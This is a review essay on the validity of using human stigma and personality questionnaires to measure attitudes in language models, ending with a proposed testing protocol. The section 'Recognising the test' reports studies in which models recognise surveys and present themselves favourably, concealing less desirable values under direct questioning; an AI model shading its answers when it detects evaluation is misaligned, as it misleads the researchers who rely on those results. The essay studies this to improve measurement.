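Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of forcing an answer. Their questionnaire has 62 political statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. When they listed the options without insisting on a choice, four of their ten models gave no usable answers, and the most compliant model gave usable answers 76% of the time. They read 100 of the unusable answers, and 95 emphasised that the model could not express an opinion. Most gave arguments for both sides, and six were outright refusals. A forced choice hides these responses, and a "do not know" option would capture only part of what they contain.

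They then reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example replacing "opinion" with "view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. The differences in total score were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, although both models stayed in the same quadrant of the political chart.

Letting the models write freely changed the results again. In a majority of prompts, GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did so for 23 statements. Neither model did the reverse, so the multiple-choice format apparently encouraged agreement. If it has the same effect on stigma items, it will inflate scores on instruments such as the Depression Stigma Scale, where agreement always counts as stigma.

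Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Röttger and colleagues expected better fine-tuning to make later models more stable, and Moore and colleagues cite evidence that larger models answer more consistently across multiple-choice and free-text formats. Newer models may well be more stable, but researchers still have to measure stability for each model and set of items.

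### Whether human factors reappear in models

The meaning of a questionnaire total is clear only if the items reflect the intended attribute. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with personality scales. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used pairs of opposite items, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", to measure agreement bias on a five-point scale. The average bias was close to zero among about a million people, about 0.3 points per answer for GPT-4, and about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

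If every statement on a scale is stigmatising, a 0.75-point bias toward agreeing would raise the average score by more than any gap Xu and Hu found between English and Chinese. The actual error may be smaller, because models may agree less readily with hostile statements than with harmless ones about themselves.

Sühr and colleagues next had models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire in the roles of 100 fictitious people. Human answers to this questionnaire form five groups, one for each major personality trait. None of the three models reproduced that pattern. Cronbach's alpha was still high, reaching 0.94 for Llama 2, whose answers fitted the expected factor model very badly (a comparative fit index of 0.49, where 0.95 is acceptable). Because alpha can be high even when the expected pattern is missing, Mina and colleagues' alphas for the AQ-27 also need caution.

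Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared answers from 365 British adults with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. They used a general personality questionnaire and one about dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. The newest model, GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark traits questionnaire showed no sign of a common factor. On the general questionnaire, the factor model normally used for human answers produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4.

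Researchers could still average these answers and compare the result with the human average. Peereboom and colleagues use this to show why averages mislead. A model will nearly always produce some number, and the average looks the same whether or not it reflects a trait.

The result has limits as a test of traits in language models. The human data fitted the standard model only moderately, with a fit index of 0.75. More importantly, each language model's answers varied only because of chance and temperature. Factor analysis needs respondents who differ in the trait, and repeated draws from one language model may contain no such differences even if the trait exists. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether to treat a language model as a population or as one individual, and that no instrument can be validated on a single individual.

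Assigning personas provides the missing variation, but the test then measures how well a model imitates people. The closest test with a stigma scale is in *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2025), which used a validated scale of the stigma that women experience after an abortion. The study created 627 personas with the same overall mix of ages, races, religions and other characteristics as the 627 American women in the scale's original validation study. Five models completed the scale for each persona, and a sixth failed an initial check for consistent answers.

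The table gives average scores as a percentage of each subscale's maximum.

| Subscale | Women | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries about judgement | 29 | 53 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Isolation | 35 | 27 | 29 | 16 | 38 |
| Self-judgement | 50 | 40 | 17 | 22 | 30 |
| Community condemnation | 46 | 44 | 28 | 29 | 58 |

The women scored highest on self-judgement and lowest on worries about what others would think, whereas GPT-5.4 and both Llama models scored highest on worries. Separate parts of stigma were also more closely related in the models' answers than in the women's. The correlation between worries and self-judgement was 0.42 among the women and 0.84 in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.4's correlation fell to 0.47 after Sharma and colleagues controlled for the personas' characteristics, so those characteristics had apparently raised or lowered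 both scores together.

The models' differences between groups were no more reliable. Black women in the original study worried less about judgement than White women, but four of the five models gave Black personas higher scores. Across all comparisons, the models matched the direction of the human differences 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, most of the human differences were too small to be statistically reliable, so many of the mismatches mean little.

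The models failed most clearly on behaviour. In the original study, 36% of the women had never withheld information about the abortion from someone close to them, but no model chose "never" for any persona. Sharma and colleagues had planned to test whether higher stigma went with more secrecy, as it does in people, but the models' answers varied too little for the test.

Five experts in reproductive health reviewed the results and considered some of the odd patterns plausible. A woman can be at peace with her decision and still fear other people's reactions. The original sample is also only one group of clinic patients, and a supportive chatbot need not reproduce their level of self-blame. But a researcher who wants to use a model in place of patients needs it to reproduce such patterns, and in this study it often did not.

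This study bears most directly on self-stigma and perceived stigma, because the models played members of the stigmatised group. It does not show how well a model can imitate a member of the public who rates a man with schizophrenia. Attribution theory suggests a way to test that without personas. Researchers could write vignettes that describe the same psychotic symptoms but attribute them to either a head injury or years of drug use. The theory predicts more blame and anger, and less willingness to help, when the person could have controlled the cause. If a model's AQ-27 subscale scores changed that way across many vignettes, they would at least be consistent with the theory.

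### Recognising the test

Respondents who know what a questionnaire is for can make themselves look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) examines this in several model families, again with a personality questionnaire. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. The models' answers were skewed toward socially desirable traits, more so in larger and more recent models. Telling the models that an item came from a personality survey skewed their answers in this way even when they were asked only one question.

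Stigma scales should be at least as easy to recognise, since statements about whether people with depression are weak have an obvious purpose. The scales and many articles about them are also online, where developers collect training text. Xu and Hu put each item in a separate conversation, so the model could not see the other items, but it might still have recognised an item from its wording.

Favourable self-presentation would lower stigma scores, so it cannot explain why models refused to work with the man who hears voices. If it operated there, the true rate of refusal would be even higher. But it could explain part of the gap between diagnoses. Campaigns have made prejudice about depression widely recognisable, and a model may identify a depression item as a test of prejudice more readily than an item about a man who drinks. The two conditions would then get different scores because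 the model's answers hid prejudice about depression better. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes favourable self-presentation in tests of personal values. Models avoided endorsing less desirable values, such as hedonism, when questioned directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts.

One remedy is to use items that the model cannot have read. Peereboom and colleagues chose their questionnaire on dark traits partly because it came out in December 2021, after the training data of two of their models ended. Stigma researchers could write new items that parallel the old ones and compare the scores. A large difference would suggest that familiarity with the published scale affects the model's answers.

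Another remedy is to make the answers equally flattering, so that respondents can't simply choose the one that sounds better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a personality inventory built this way. Its developers had each statement rated for desirability from 1 to 9, then formed 30 pairs of statements about different traits with ratings as close as possible. The respondent indicates which statement in a pair fits better and by how much.

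This is harder to apply to stigma, because nearly every stigmatising statement is less desirable than its opposite. Researchers could instead pair the same unflattering statement about two conditions, such as reluctance to work with someone who hears voices and reluctance to work with someone who drinks heavily. The choices would show which condition the model treats worse, but not how much stigma there is toward either, since a model that accepted both statements and one that rejected both could make the same choices.

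### The case for using the scales anyway

Researchers who use these instruments have reasonable replies to the criticisms. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices cannot capture all of a model's positions, but defends them as a consistent, practical way to compare many models. It also cites evidence that models' political leanings point in the same direction across questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results fit this defence better than their title suggests, because paraphrasing changed how far left each model appeared but not whether it was left or right of centre.

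A model's preference for one answer letter or for agreement should distort the stigma percentages more than the ranking of conditions. The preference affects every vignette that uses the same options, so much of its effect should cancel when researchers subtract one condition's score from another's. It doesn't cancel completely, because such preferences matter most when the model is undecided, and the model may be more undecided about one condition than another.

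Human scales have untidy factor structures too. The OMS-HC has had three factors in one country and four in another, and clinicians still find it useful. It is therefore fair not to demand perfect fit from models, but the structure still has to be tested. The problems in models also go further than an extra factor or a misplaced item, since several analyses could not produce a result.

The most practical defence is that a harmful answer is harmful whether or not an attitude lies behind it. For example, the objection to a chatbot telling a user to avoid people with schizophrenia doesn't depend on factor analysis. But this argument supports testing advice directly. A researcher who infers the advice from a survey answer is again relying on the score as a measure of something else.

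*Position* (2025) takes the opposite view and calls for new tests designed for AI. It argues that scores from people and models are comparable only if measurement invariance holds between them, and uses a personality test to illustrate a case where it does not. New tests could use the requests that people send to chatbots, but they would lack the decades of human results that make the existing scales attractive, so researchers would have to collect new answers from people as well. That loss seems acceptable when the goal is to measure harm to users, but the old vignettes remain the better choice for studying whether models have absorbed the public's attitudes.

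### A minimum protocol

A sound study does not need to settle whether a model can hold an attitude. It needs to state what its scores stand for and test the assumptions behind that claim. The following steps would be a minimum:

1. State before testing whether the scores are meant to show imitation of the public, learned associations or likely advice.
2. Keep the published items and response range, and report every change. Add newly written items with the same meaning to check for familiarity.
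3. Use several cases for each condition, matched for severity, with a daily troubles control.
4. Put each item in at least ten wordings and rotate the response options.
5. Record the probability of every option where the developer makes it available, and otherwise draw repeated answers at a normal temperature. Report "do not know" and refusals as separate results.
6. Balance favourable and unfavourable statements so that agreement bias can be calculated and removed.
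7. Report social contact, predicted violence and each subscale separately.
8. Calculate uncertainty from the variation between cases, items and wordings, without counting repeated runs as new respondents.
9. Have the same models answer realistic requests for advice, and ask raters who do not know the questionnaire scores to judge the replies.

The cost is modest. Four conditions with five cases each, six items, ten wordings and four option orders require

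4 × 5 × 6 × 10 × 4 = 4,800 prompts

for each model, a little under five times as many as Moore and colleagues used. Writing the matched cases and rating the advice would take much more effort than running the prompts.

Researchers could then calculate the gap between schizophrenia and depression for each of the 40 combinations of wording and option order. If the gap ranged from 12 to 35 percentage points, the ranking would be secure, although any single figure for the gap would be misleading. A range from −10 to 35 would not support a ranking.

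Some claims need more than this minimum. To report that a model has less stigma than the public, researchers would have to give people the same items in the same format and test measurement invariance, using many models as respondents. To use a model in place of human participants, they would have to show that it reproduces known differences between groups and known links with behaviour. The models in Sharma and colleagues' study failed to do this.
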